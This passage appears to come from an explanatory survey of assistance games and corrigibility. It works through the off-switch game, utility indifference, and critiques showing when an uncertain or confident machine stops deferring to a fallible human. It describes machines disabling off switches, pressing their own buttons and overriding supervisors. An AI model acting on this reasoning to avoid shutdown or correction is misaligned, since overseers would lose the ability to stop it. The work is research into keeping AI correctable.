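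More than one pair can fit, because two actions may serve equally well as signals. Either assignment of meanings then works, as long as both players use the same one. The two cooks who followed different plans for the same sandwich had this problem. The method is also slow, since it still requires solving a modified POMDP.

People and machines that play together repeatedly might settle on a convention through experience. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies this case and measures "assistance regret", the gap between what the pair earns over many rounds and what the best joint plan would have earned. It presents the first algorithms proven to learn efficiently in repeated assistance games.

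Lazarski and Fisac look for games in which a convention emerges in a single round of reasoning. They return to the two stacked blocks, where shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human places one block, then the robot places the other. If the literal robot initially gives A a probability of b, then after she puts a block at the side, it gives A a probability of at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it assumes she is. This is below one half when b is below 1/3, so the robot that started at 25% built B whichever first move she made.

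The pragmatic robot interprets a human's move in stages. It first models a human who ignores the robot and a literal robot that learns from her. It then predicts what a second human would do if she could foresee the literal robot's response, and interprets the real human's move as if this second human had made it.

This works only if the imaginary literal robot makes occasional mistakes. In an example where b = 25%, each correctly placed block scores 1 and each misplaced block scores −1. A literal robot that never erred would complete B after either first move. A human who wanted B would then have no preference between the two moves, so the choice of move would convey no information.

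If the literal robot is instead noisily rational, with a reliability of 1, it is only 60% confident in B after a block at the side, and it spoils the shape 40% of the time. After a block on top, it is certain of B and spoils the shape 12% of the time. A human who wants B expects 1.76 from starting on top and 1.20 from starting at the side, while one who wants A expects −0.24 from the top and 0.80 from the side. The best first move now depends on which shape the human wants, so the pragmatic robot can infer the shape from that move.

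Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies under two conditions. Each first move must be the best signal for at most one goal, and the human and robot must still be able to get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Their algorithm checks both conditions, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions open to each player. The block game meets both conditions, but the office-supplies game meets neither, because its three first moves have to cover infinitely many values of θ and the human with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 in reward to signal her goal.

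In the block game, after a block is placed at the side, the pragmatic robot's belief in A approaches certainty as the human approaches perfect rationality, provided that belief started above zero. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot corrigible, meaning that the human can still direct it to the right shape whatever it believed at first. Most people use the term more broadly, to include accepting changes and shutdown.

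The result depends on her noticing fairly small differences in expected reward. When b = 25% and her own reliability is 1, the robot's belief in A reaches only 40% after a block at the side, no better than the literal robot's limit. When her reliability is 5, it reaches 86%. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method by calculation, with two shapes and no human participants. They leave games in which one move is the best signal for several goals for later work.

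### When people do not teach

A pragmatic robot can misread someone who isn't trying to tell it anything. A person who wants B and ignores the robot has no reason to prefer either first move, so she starts at the side half the time. When she does, the robot infers that she wants A and builds the wrong shape.

Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan examined this risk in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019). They proved that in any game with a shared reward, a robot that mistakes a teacher for a literal human does at least as well as one that mistakes a literal human for a teacher. A teacher chooses her best response to a literal robot, so the pair gets at least as much reward as it would if she acted literally. If she does act literally, a literal robot responds in the best way available, so a robot that assumes she is teaching can do no better. Their experiments with human data supported the result.

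The block game shows what is at stake. If people want A 25% of the time and both players otherwise choose perfectly, the pair finishes the right shape this often:

| | She ignores the robot | She teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 75% | 75% |
| Pragmatic robot | 62.5% | 100% |

The theorem compares the two mistakes, here 75% and 62.5%. The pragmatic robot can still be the better choice, because it gains more when it is right about her than it loses when it is wrong. With these numbers, it does better overall if more than a third of people teach. Designers would need to know that share, which probably varies with the task and with how well people understand the machine.

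Lazarski and Fisac reply to this criticism that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome because it responds more to what they do, even if its model of them is inaccurate. The block game partly supports this. The literal robot never builds A, whatever the person does, while the pragmatic robot will build either shape for someone who has worked out that her first block decides which. This is a good argument for a robot that the same person uses every day, but a weak one when someone is using the robot for the first time and doesn't know that it will treat her first block as a message.

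## Why an uncertain machine lets itself be switched off

Someone who has no time to teach a machine can still try to switch it off, but a machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to stop her. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for fetching coffee and 0 if someone switches it off first, and it estimates a one-in-five chance of being switched off. Its expected reward is 8 if it leaves the switch alone and 10 if it disables the switch before setting out. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Having a goal that it can't reach once it is off is enough to give the robot this incentive, even without a survival instinct.

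### Making the machine indifferent

An early proposal, in Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), was to make an AI indifferent to being destroyed. Armstrong imagines people guarding an AI, ready to blow it up if it turns on them. A sufficiently clever AI would take control of the explosives or of the person holding the detonator, but an indifferent one would have no reason to interfere.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) worked out the mathematics for a shutdown button. They call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. It must let its programmers change it or turn it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair its safety measures when they break, or at least report the fault, and make sure that any new systems it builds obey shutdown commands.

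In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for the ordinary task, U_N, and another for shutting down, U_S. (A utility function scores outcomes, much as a reward function does.) The obvious design has the agent use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down on command is worth 2, and the chance of a press is one half. The agent's expected utility is then 6. If it could trick the programmers into never pressing the button, it would get 10, so it gains from the trick if carrying it out loses less than 4. Raising the value of shutting down to 20 creates the opposite problem, because the agent now gains by provoking the programmers into pressing the button. Setting that value to exactly 10 removes both incentives,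 but only until the utility the agent expects from the task changes.

Utility indifference recalculates the payment after every action. If the agent's first action is a, it receives

- U_N, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a], if somebody does

where E stands for an expected value. The two added terms don't depend on what the agent does after the press, so at that point it still does whatever U_S rates highest, which is to shut down. They also make its expected utility the same with a press as without one. The agent will therefore not give up any of U_N, however little, to make a press less likely.

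Soares and colleagues show that this agent still isn't corrigible. Until someone presses the button, it behaves as though it were certain that nobody ever would. For example, if it is writing software to control heavy machinery, it won't make the machinery obey a shutdown command if doing so would take slightly longer.

An indifferent agent may also press its own button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. But it could first build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value of U_N given no press rises to 10. The agent maximises this value, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this, but they saw no easy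 way to make an indifferent agent keep its switch working.

*The Off Switch*, a talk by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, traces this problem to the fixed reward. People put an off switch on a machine because they don't yet know whether they will want to use it. A fixed reward forces them to decide beforehand. If the reward favours running, the machine resists shutdown, and if it favours being off, the machine switches itself off and is useless.

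### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) replaces the fixed reward with a small assistance game. The robot can take an action worth U to the human, and having the robot off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and can act at once, propose the action and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. Acting at once includes any way of bypassing the off switch.

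| The robot's choice | Payoff if she would allow the action | Payoff if she would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The zero assigned to stopping is only a reference point, because U is the difference in value between carrying on and stopping. Soares and colleagues note that stopping can itself be dangerous, for instance when a machine is halfway through putting up a building. In that case, the danger of stopping makes U larger.

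Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U to her. If the robot waits, it gets U when she agrees and 0 when she doesn't, for an expected value of E[π(U)U]. If it doesn't ask, the best it can do is the larger of E[U], from acting, and 0, from switching itself off. The incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational human allows the action when U is 0 or more and switches the robot off when U is negative. Let G be the sum of the positive values of U, each multiplied by its probability, and let B be the same sum for the sizes of the negative values. Acting at once is worth G − B, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth G, because the human blocks every bad outcome and none of the good ones. Waiting is therefore better than acting by B and better than switching off by G, and Δ is the smaller of the two. Neither B nor G can be negative,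 so Δ can't be either. If the robot gives some probability to good outcomes and some to bad ones, B and G are both positive, and so is Δ. This is Theorem 1 of the paper.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) retells an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that she agrees, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Δ = 18 − 10 = 8. The gain comes from avoiding a 40% chance of a booking she doesn't want, with an average loss of 20 (0.4 × 20 = 8).

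Rob should ask even if it is fairly confident, although asking then gains less. Neth moves the range to between −10 and +90, so that Rob is 90% sure Alice will like the hotel. Booking at once is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Δ falls to 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when the robot's belief is a normal distribution. With a mean of 10, Δ is about 7.6 when the standard deviation is 30 and about 0.8 when it is 10. With a standard deviation of 30, raising the mean from 10 to 30 lowers Δ from about 7.6 to 2.5.

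If Rob is certain of U, Δ is πU − U = −(1 − π)U for a good action and πU − 0 = πU for a bad one. (The paper prints these two cases the wrong way round.) Neither can be positive, because π lies between 0 and 1. If Rob knows that the hotel is worth 10 to Alice but sees a 5% chance that she will turn it down by mistake, asking loses 0.5 on average. Even if she never makes a mistake, Δ is 0, so Rob has no more reason to keep its off switch working than the indifferent agent had.

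### Why a power cut is different

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to an older one about the value of information. As Neth explains, I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can never be expected to make a decision-maker worse off, under assumptions that include maximising expected utility. In symbols,

Σ P(e) · max EU(f | e) ≥ max EU(f)

where the sum runs over the possible pieces of evidence e, each maximum is over the available actions f, and EU is expected utility. The left side is the value of choosing after seeing the evidence, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side can't be smaller, because the decision-maker could always ignore the evidence and do what it would have done anyway. It is larger if some piece of evidence would change the choice. Alice's answer tells Rob whether U is above or below 0, which is all Rob needs to know to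 decide whether to book.

A power cut is equally likely whether the hotel is worth 60 to Alice or −40, so Rob would learn nothing about the hotel from one. Suppose that waiting exposes Rob to a 40% chance of a power cut that stops the booking, the same as the chance that Alice would say no. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 less than booking at once. Rob therefore has reason to protect itself against power cuts and to leave Alice's switch alone. A backup battery would serve both purposes, provided it doesn't keep Rob running when Alice pulls the plug.

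The same arithmetic applies if Rob's designers model Alice as part of the environment and give her a fixed probability of pressing the switch. Waiting is then worth a weighted average of what Rob gets from acting and from being off, which can't be higher than the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore consider it crucial that Alice chooses according to what the action is worth to her.

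Greater uncertainty raises Δ, the machine's incentive to defer, but too much makes the machine less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game in which a designer builds a robot for customers with different tastes, and the robot gets a noisy indication of what each one wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Uncertainty beyond that point reduced its value to the customer, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. An assistant that knows nothing about Alice's tastes would always check with her, but it would waste her time with hotels she was never going to accept.

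### What the argument assumes

The argument for asking assumes that Rob's only aim is to benefit Alice, that Rob doesn't know whether the hotel would benefit her, that she will agree to it if and only if it would, that asking has no drawbacks, and that Rob has no other way to find out what she wants. Researchers have questioned all five assumptions, and the hotel example shows roughly how far each can be weakened before Rob stops asking.

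Suppose Rob has a small aim of its own and values any booking at b, perhaps because its maker earns a commission. Booking at once is then worth 10 + b to Rob, and asking is worth 18 + 0.6b, so Rob books without asking if b is above 20. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) assumes that the robot has no aim besides satisfying human preferences, but explicitly does not endorse this assumption.

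Soares and colleagues raised a related objection before the off-switch game existed. A machine that is uncertain about its utility function can still resist correction if its designers made it uncertain about the wrong thing. In their deliberately simple example, an agent has to maximise people's internal satisfaction but doesn't know what produces it. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this problem by defining U as the action's value to the human, though engineers would still have to build a machine with that aim.

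Whether Rob should ask depends on both how uncertain it is and how much the question inconveniences Alice. As Rob gets to know Alice, its belief narrows and Δ shrinks. When the hotel could be worth from −40 to +60 to her, asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience is less than 8. When the range is −10 to +90, the limit is 0.5, and the inconvenience to a busy person could easily exceed that. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a version with a penalty for deferring. Neth mentions a less obvious drawback, which is that a proposal might change what Alice wants, much as Russell argues that social media software changes its users.

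The assumption about Alice's judgement has attracted the most criticism. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. In the signalling-game analysis, deferring to a human of limited rationality is never the best choice for a machine with no uncertainty, which agrees with the calculation for a Rob that is certain of U. The argument also assumes that Alice sees everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and describes a case where giving the human more information makes the machine defer less often.

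Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that Alice's decision is the only source of information in their model. Suppose Rob could read her travel diary and learn exactly what the hotel was worth to her. Rob would then make the bookings she would have approved, for the same expected value of 18. It would gain nothing from letting her keep the switch, so it could disable the switch, read the diary and decide for itself.

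### Neth's objections

Neth has two objections to the claim that uncertainty guarantees deference. The first is that a machine might not value learning. Good's theorem applies to a decision-maker that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Under some other theories of rational choice, a decision-maker gives extra weight to the worst outcomes or uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. It may then reject free information because it could be misleading. Neth cites an argument that theories giving extra weight to the worst outcomes describe many people's preferences better than expected utility does, and thinks designers might reasonably want machines that share this caution.

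Neth also doubts that a machine could be certain of updating correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, and so is approximating it, which means that no known method can do either quickly in every case. A machine with an accurate model of its own workings would also assign some probability to their failing. Neth argues that if there is any chance of a faulty update, however small, there is some situation in which the machine would maximise expected utility by refusing free information.

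This objection is stronger against Good's theorem than against the original game. If Alice judges perfectly and her decision takes effect automatically, asking gives U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Whatever the true value of U, Rob does at least as well by asking as by booking or by doing nothing. Even a machine that considered only the worst case would have no reason not to ask, and Rob wouldn't have to update its beliefs. The objection becomes stronger again if Alice's answers can be wrong, or if Rob has to interpret them before it acts. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that it matters whether Alice's decision takes effect automatically.

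His second objection is that Rob may not expect to learn what Alice really prefers. It might mishear her, she might be lying or deceiving herself, or she might have strategic reasons to hide what she wants. Suppose that her answer is the opposite of her true preference with probability ε, and that Rob is 90% sure she will like the hotel. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

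while booking at once is still worth 40. Rob should ask only if ε is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. In Russell's original example, where the range is −40 to +60, asking is worth 18 − 26ε and booking is worth 10, so Rob should ask unless more than 31% of her answers are wrong. For any error rate above zero, however small, Neth can construct a case in which Rob doesn't ask, by making Rob more confident.

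Good's theorem still holds in these cases, so Rob doesn't expect to do worse by listening to Alice. At ε = 2%, hearing a no lowers Rob's estimate of the booking's value from 40 to about 2.8. This is still above 0, so if Rob is free to choose after hearing her answer, it will book the hotel anyway. The designers could make her refusal binding, but then asking is worth only 39.7, and Rob does better to book without asking. Neth concludes that valuing information and deferring are different, and that the analogy between them is weaker than Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest.

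A referee for the journal replied that Rob is right not to defer if Alice is likely to have given the wrong answer. Neth accepts this if Rob's prior, the belief it starts with, is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify correctly what people want, since the machine would defer anyway. If deferring depends on the machine's prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

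Neth doesn't think designers can solve this by building a machine that ignores the possibility of misleading answers, either. Such a machine would have a poor model of people and would do badly at tasks like Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate with and betray one another. He therefore doubts that anyone would use it for important work.

Another referee asked whether failures to defer would be common enough to matter. Neth answers that people often send misleading signals about what they want, and that a single failure could be irreversible. He borrows an example from Russell of a machine whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough that people would accept this, it goes ahead without asking.

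Neth is right that the theorem guarantees nothing once answers can mislead, but he doesn't estimate how often a machine would fail to defer. The two thresholds in the hotel example suggest that most failures would come from confident machines, since the unsure Rob keeps asking even when three answers in ten are wrong. Alice is slightly better off on average when the confident Rob doesn't ask, provided its belief is accurate. Otherwise, it may book a hotel she hates without giving her the chance to refuse.

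## When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that if a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board, it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car has almost no uncertainty about what it should do, which is to drive safely to the school. The child might press the switch for any reason and could hardly tell if something were wrong with the driving. This objection is about the child's judgement, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

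A machine working with a person who may make mistakes has to weigh its own uncertainty against her error rate. The difficulty is that the machine makes this judgment itself and can overestimate its own ability. A self-driving car that does so will override a competent adult as it should override a toddler.

### How many errors a machine will tolerate

The example of Rob, the assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, shows how the two quantities trade off. Suppose again that Alice gives the wrong answer with fixed probability e, whatever the hotel is worth to her. The first two rows of the table are the cases from Neth's objection, and in the third, Rob is even more confident.

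| Value of the booking to Alice | Chance that it is bad | Booking at once | Asking | Rob asks while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 40% | 10 | 18 − 26e | 31% |
| −10 to +90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 − 41e | 1.2% |
| −5 to +95 | 5% | 45 | 45.125 − 45.25e | 0.3% |

Between the first row and the last, the chance of a bad booking falls by a factor of 8, but Rob's tolerance for Alice's errors falls by a factor of more than 100. Bad bookings become milder as well as rarer, so the loss that Alice could prevent shrinks from 8 (40% of 20) to 0.125 (5% of 2.5), while the value of the good bookings that she could block by mistake grows from 18 to about 45. If Alice is right 99 times out of 100, she keeps her veto in the first two rows and loses it in the third. When Rob is as confident as in the last row, he defers only to a human who is wrong less than once in 300 decisions, and no real supervisor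 is that reliable about anything difficult.

Instead of ignoring Alice, Rob can help her make fewer mistakes. Suppose e is 35% in the first row. Asking once is worth 8.9, so Rob would book without asking. If Rob could ask three times and go with the majority, and if her errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only 28% of the time and asking would be worth 10.7. Repetition wouldn't help if she misunderstood the question the same way each time. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a machine whose objective is instead to preserve people's ability to reach their goals. That machine has a reason to ask for confirmation because it predicts that people will make mistakes.

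### Errors that hardly matter

A fixed error rate is a harsh assumption, since it makes Alice as likely to refuse a hotel she would love as one she barely likes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a noisily rational human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β is the reciprocal of the reliability parameter λ, so a larger β means more mistakes.

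In the last row of the table, Rob stops asking when a fixed error rate passes 0.3%. If Alice is instead noisily rational, Rob keeps asking until β is about 3.3, when she gives the wrong answer about 4% of the time. Most of those errors concern hotels that are worth almost nothing to her either way, so they do little harm.

For a machine whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive a formula for the incentive to defer:

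Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

C is the event that she overrules what the machine would have done alone. If μ is positive, the machine would have acted, so she corrects it by switching it off. If μ is negative, it would have switched itself off, so she corrects it by letting it act. The second term, |μ| Pr(C), is the loss we would expect if these corrections happened at random.

The first term is what the machine gains because her corrections are not random. The slope π′ is how much the probability that she allows the action rises with each unit of U, the action's value to her, and E[π′] is the average slope over the values the machine thinks U could take. The variance σ² multiplies this average because good judgement is worth more when the possible values are further apart. The formula follows from a standard property of the normal distribution, E[U π(U)] = μ E[π] + σ² E[π′], after subtracting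 the value of the machine's best choice without asking her.

If μ = 10 and β = 10, Alice refuses a booking 27% of the time when it is worth 10 to her, but less than 1% of the time when it is worth 50.

| | Unsure machine (σ = 30) | Confident machine (σ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from her judgement, σ² E[π′] | 9.91 | 1.78 |
| Loss if corrections were random, 10 × Pr(C) | 3.87 | 3.03 |
| Incentive to defer, Δ | 6.04 | −1.25 |

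If Alice were perfectly rational, both machines would defer to her, with an incentive of about 7.6 for the unsure machine and 0.8 for the confident one. Her mistakes modestly reduce the unsure machine's incentive to defer and make the confident machine's negative.

If μ is exactly 0, the second term vanishes, and the machine defers to anyone whose approval becomes more likely as the action gets better, however noisy her choices are, because it has no prior preference that her mistakes could override. If her approval does not rise with value on average, the first term is zero or negative and the machine never gains by deferring. It also gains little by deferring to someone who almost always gives the same answer, because E[π′] is then close to zero.

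### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

Normal beliefs and this particular pattern of errors are convenient for the mathematics, but there is no reason to expect either in practice. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues drop both in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*. Their human is "p-rational", meaning that she picks the better option with probability p, and p may differ between good and bad actions. They reduce the machine's decision to five numbers:

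- p₊, the probability that the action is good
- g, what a good action is worth on average
- l, what a bad action loses on average
- r₊, the probability that she judges correctly when the action is good
- r₋, the probability that she judges correctly when it is bad

The expected values of the machine's three choices are then

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Act at once | p₊ g − (1 − p₊) l |
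| Propose and wait | p₊ r₊ g − (1 − p₊)(1 − r₋) l |

(The theorem as printed has r₋ in the last term where it should have 1 − r₋, which would mean that she does more harm the better she judges. The proof has the correct form.)

In the first hotel example, asking is worth 18 r₊ − 8(1 − r₋), compared with 10 for booking without asking. If Alice catches every bad hotel but also refuses half the good ones, asking is worth 9, and Rob books without her. If she accepts every good hotel and half the bad ones, asking is worth 14, and Rob asks. Even if she approves everything, Rob loses nothing by asking, because it would have booked the hotel anyway. Only wrong refusals give a machine a reason to avoid supervision if it expects its plan to be good, and only wrong approvals do if it expects the plan to be bad.

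A machine's willingness to defer is therefore a poor measure of how safe it is. If Alice approves everything, Rob has no reason to go around her, but she will never stop it from doing harm. Protection depends on r₋, her ability to recognise a bad plan, which may be lowest where the machine needs help most. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. People working without help answered 43.5% correctly where the model was right and only 19.3% where it was wrong. Overall, they answered about 28% correctly, compared with 38% for the model. Showing people the model's two best answers helped significantly only where the model was right. These questions had correct answers, and Alice presumably knows more about her own taste in hotels than about a hard exam question. But many decisions a supervisor would have to veto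 depend on facts as well as taste.

Wängberg and colleagues' result covers any belief, but it does not cover every pattern of human error, although they present it as doing so. The five numbers are enough only if Alice's error rate does not depend on how good a good action is or how bad a bad one is. A noisily rational Alice breaks this condition because she rarely errs about the hotels that matter. Putting her average error rates into the formula therefore makes her seem less useful than she is. To correct this, the machine would have to weight each possible mistake by the loss it would cause.

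Allowing beliefs that aren't normal distributions makes a large difference when there is a small chance of disaster. Suppose a machine is 99% sure that its plan is worth 10 and thinks there is a 1% chance that it would lose 500. The plan is worth 4.9 on average. If the human errs at a fixed rate, the machine should ask unless that rate is above 34%. A machine with a normally distributed belief, the same mean and the same 1% chance of harm would stop asking at an error rate of only 0.15%, because it expects almost any harm to be slight. Whether a machine will defer therefore depends much more on how much it thinks it could lose than on how sure it is that its plan is good. A designer who wants a capable machine to keep deferring has to make sure that its belief includes possible disasters.

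*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two machines supervised by a p-rational human. Each machine can take one of two actions or ask the human to choose. When the machines are unsure whether their interests conflict, in some cases one of them becomes *more* likely to ask as the human becomes less rational. The thresholds for Rob don't carry over, because each machine is responding to the other as well as to her. The result comes from calculated equilibria of small games with chosen payoffs, and it is unclear how common such cases would be in other settings.

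### The cost of too much doubt

Designers might try to keep a robot correctable by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. This strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, as the version of the off-switch game with a designer and many customers showed. For example, if the robot treats a customer's indication of what she wants as less reliable than it is, it discards information it needs to pick a good proposal.

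Suppose Alice judges perfectly and Rob can propose one of two hotels to her. One is worth 30 to her and the other −20, and she has given a hint that points to the right one 80% of the time. If Rob follows the hint, asking is worth 24 and booking at once is worth 20, so Δ, its incentive to ask, is 4. If Rob ignores the hint and picks at random, asking is worth 15 and booking at once is worth 5. This raises Δ to 10 but leaves Alice worse off by 9.

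The loss grows with the number of options. If only one of ten hotels suits her, a Rob that follows the hint is still worth 24, while a Rob that ignores it is worth 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident machine will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

Too much doubt is probably easier to notice than overconfidence. Alice will soon complain about an assistant that keeps proposing unsuitable hotels, but an overconfident one may seem excellent until she tries to stop it. This is a reason to err on the side of doubt where a mistake could be irreversible. Companies would be hard to persuade, though, because their customers would notice the lost value long before they noticed the extra safety.

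### Learning from a fallible human's choices

So far, we have taken the machine's belief about U as given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, the machine learns it from the same fallible human who will later supervise it. (In a signalling game, one player knows something and sends a message, and the other acts on it.) They criticise Wängberg and colleagues for leaving out this learning and for representing a human who errs as one who tries to get the worst outcome. The first criticism is fair, but the second matters less because, with only two options, a mistake always means picking the worse one, whatever caused it.

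In one example, a cook wants to improve her risotto, and the machine's only data are her choices in a series of comparisons between two amounts of butter. It fits a Gaussian process to these choices, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for every amount of butter, including those she never compared. The machine can then impose a new recipe, x, keep her usual one, o, or propose x and let her decide. In both the original comparisons and the final decision, her estimate of each recipe includes a random error, so she is likely to confuse two recipes she likes about equally but unlikely to confuse a good one with a terrible one.

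Their main theorem has four cases.

| | She never errs | She sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is certain what she likes | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
| The machine is uncertain | Deferring is always best | It depends on the amounts of doubt and error |

The top right cell matches the earlier calculation, in which a Rob that is certain of U can only lose by asking someone who makes mistakes. A machine therefore needs to be uncertain to defer to a fallible human, but the bottom right cell shows that uncertainty is not enough.

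In that cell, the incentive to defer has the same form as the normal-distribution formula from *The Off-Switch Game*, but with a different curve for her errors. Suppose the machine expects the new recipe to be better by 10, with a standard deviation of 10. It then defers as long as the standard deviation of her error in comparing the two is below about 8.8. If the machine's own standard deviation is 30, that limit rises to about 73.

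Benavoli and colleagues also try a second model of error, in which the human cannot tell two recipes apart if their values differ by less than some limit. Uncertainty still matters, but a machine that is certain now loses nothing by deferring when the difference is large enough for her to see. The result that such a machine always loses by deferring therefore depends on her making at least a few errors about large differences. Even if the human never errs, a machine that is certain gains nothing by asking her, so any penalty for the extra message makes it act alone. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who want to keep their supervisory role not to penalise the machine for communicating.

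The human's fallibility also affects what the machine should propose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, considers an AI assistant that advises a customer service employee on refunds. It compares several rules for choosing a proposal. A "collaborative" assistant picks the proposal with the best expected result, given that the employee may misjudge it, while a "corporate" assistant picks the one she is most likely to accept.

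Suppose one proposal has an average improvement of 8 with a standard deviation of 2, and another has an average improvement of 0 with a standard deviation of 30. If the employee's error has a standard deviation of 10, she accepts the first 78% of the time and the second half the time. The corporate assistant counts approvals as successes, so it proposes the first. After allowing for her mistakes, the first is worth 6.4 and the second is worth 11.4, because she will usually turn the second down if it is bad.

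Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon tested their theorem in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. They gave the machine four ways of estimating what the human wanted. Three of these kept some uncertainty, and the machines using them deferred at similar rates. The fourth kept only the most probable estimate, and the machine using it never deferred. This follows from the theorem, which shows that a machine with no uncertainty never defers to someone who errs.

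They conclude that designers should not estimate what people want with models that give only a single prediction, such as a standard neural network. The advice is sound but incomplete, because a network that also reports its uncertainty can still be overconfident. Rob is uncertain in every row of the hotel table, yet in the last row it still overrules anyone who is wrong more than about once in 360 decisions.

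## What happens to deference once the machine has learned

Rob's job as Alice's booking assistant includes learning her taste in hotels, but the more it learns, the less it gains by asking her.

### How fast the incentive shrinks

The off-switch game with a normally distributed belief shows how quickly this happens. If the human is rational and the belief has a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive to defer is

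Δ = σ φ(μ/σ) − μ Φ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(−μ/σ) is the probability that the action would harm her. With the mean held at 10, the figures are

| Standard deviation σ | Chance that the action is harmful | Incentive to defer Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31% | 3.96 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 2.3% | 0.04 |
| 2.5 | 0.003% | 0.00002 |

Halving σ from 10 to 5 divides Δ by about 20, and halving it again divides Δ by more than 2,000. Δ stays above zero as long as the machine has any doubt about whether the action is good. But at σ = 5, the machine acts without asking if asking reduces the payoff by more than 0.04, or if the human gives the wrong answer more than 0.4% of the time. At σ = 20, those limits are 3.96 and 22%.

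A machine could reduce σ from 20 to 5 with only 15 observations of what Alice wants, if each has an error with a standard deviation of 20. The mean of its belief also moves as it learns, and sometimes ends up near zero, where asking is still worth about 2 at σ = 5. Averaged over everything the machine might learn from those 15 observations, Δ falls from 3.96 to 0.22. An experienced machine therefore still asks about close calls, but it stops asking about actions it has come to consider clearly good. If it has learned the wrong thing, those are the actions Alice most needs to stop.

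### When disobedience pays

The off-switch game takes the machine's belief as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that forms its belief from the orders it receives. In each round, the human orders an action and the robot then chooses what to do. Every action has a list of features, such as how much noise it makes and how much dirt it removes, and θ sets how much each feature matters to her. What the robot does in one round has no effect on the next, so it never gains by experimenting. The robot always hears her order before it acts, so the paper examines whether it complies rather than whether it asks.

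Milli and colleagues measure a robot's obedience and its autonomy advantage. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows a person's order. The autonomy advantage is how much more reward the robot earns, on average, than it would by following the order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so it can never do better than the person giving the orders.

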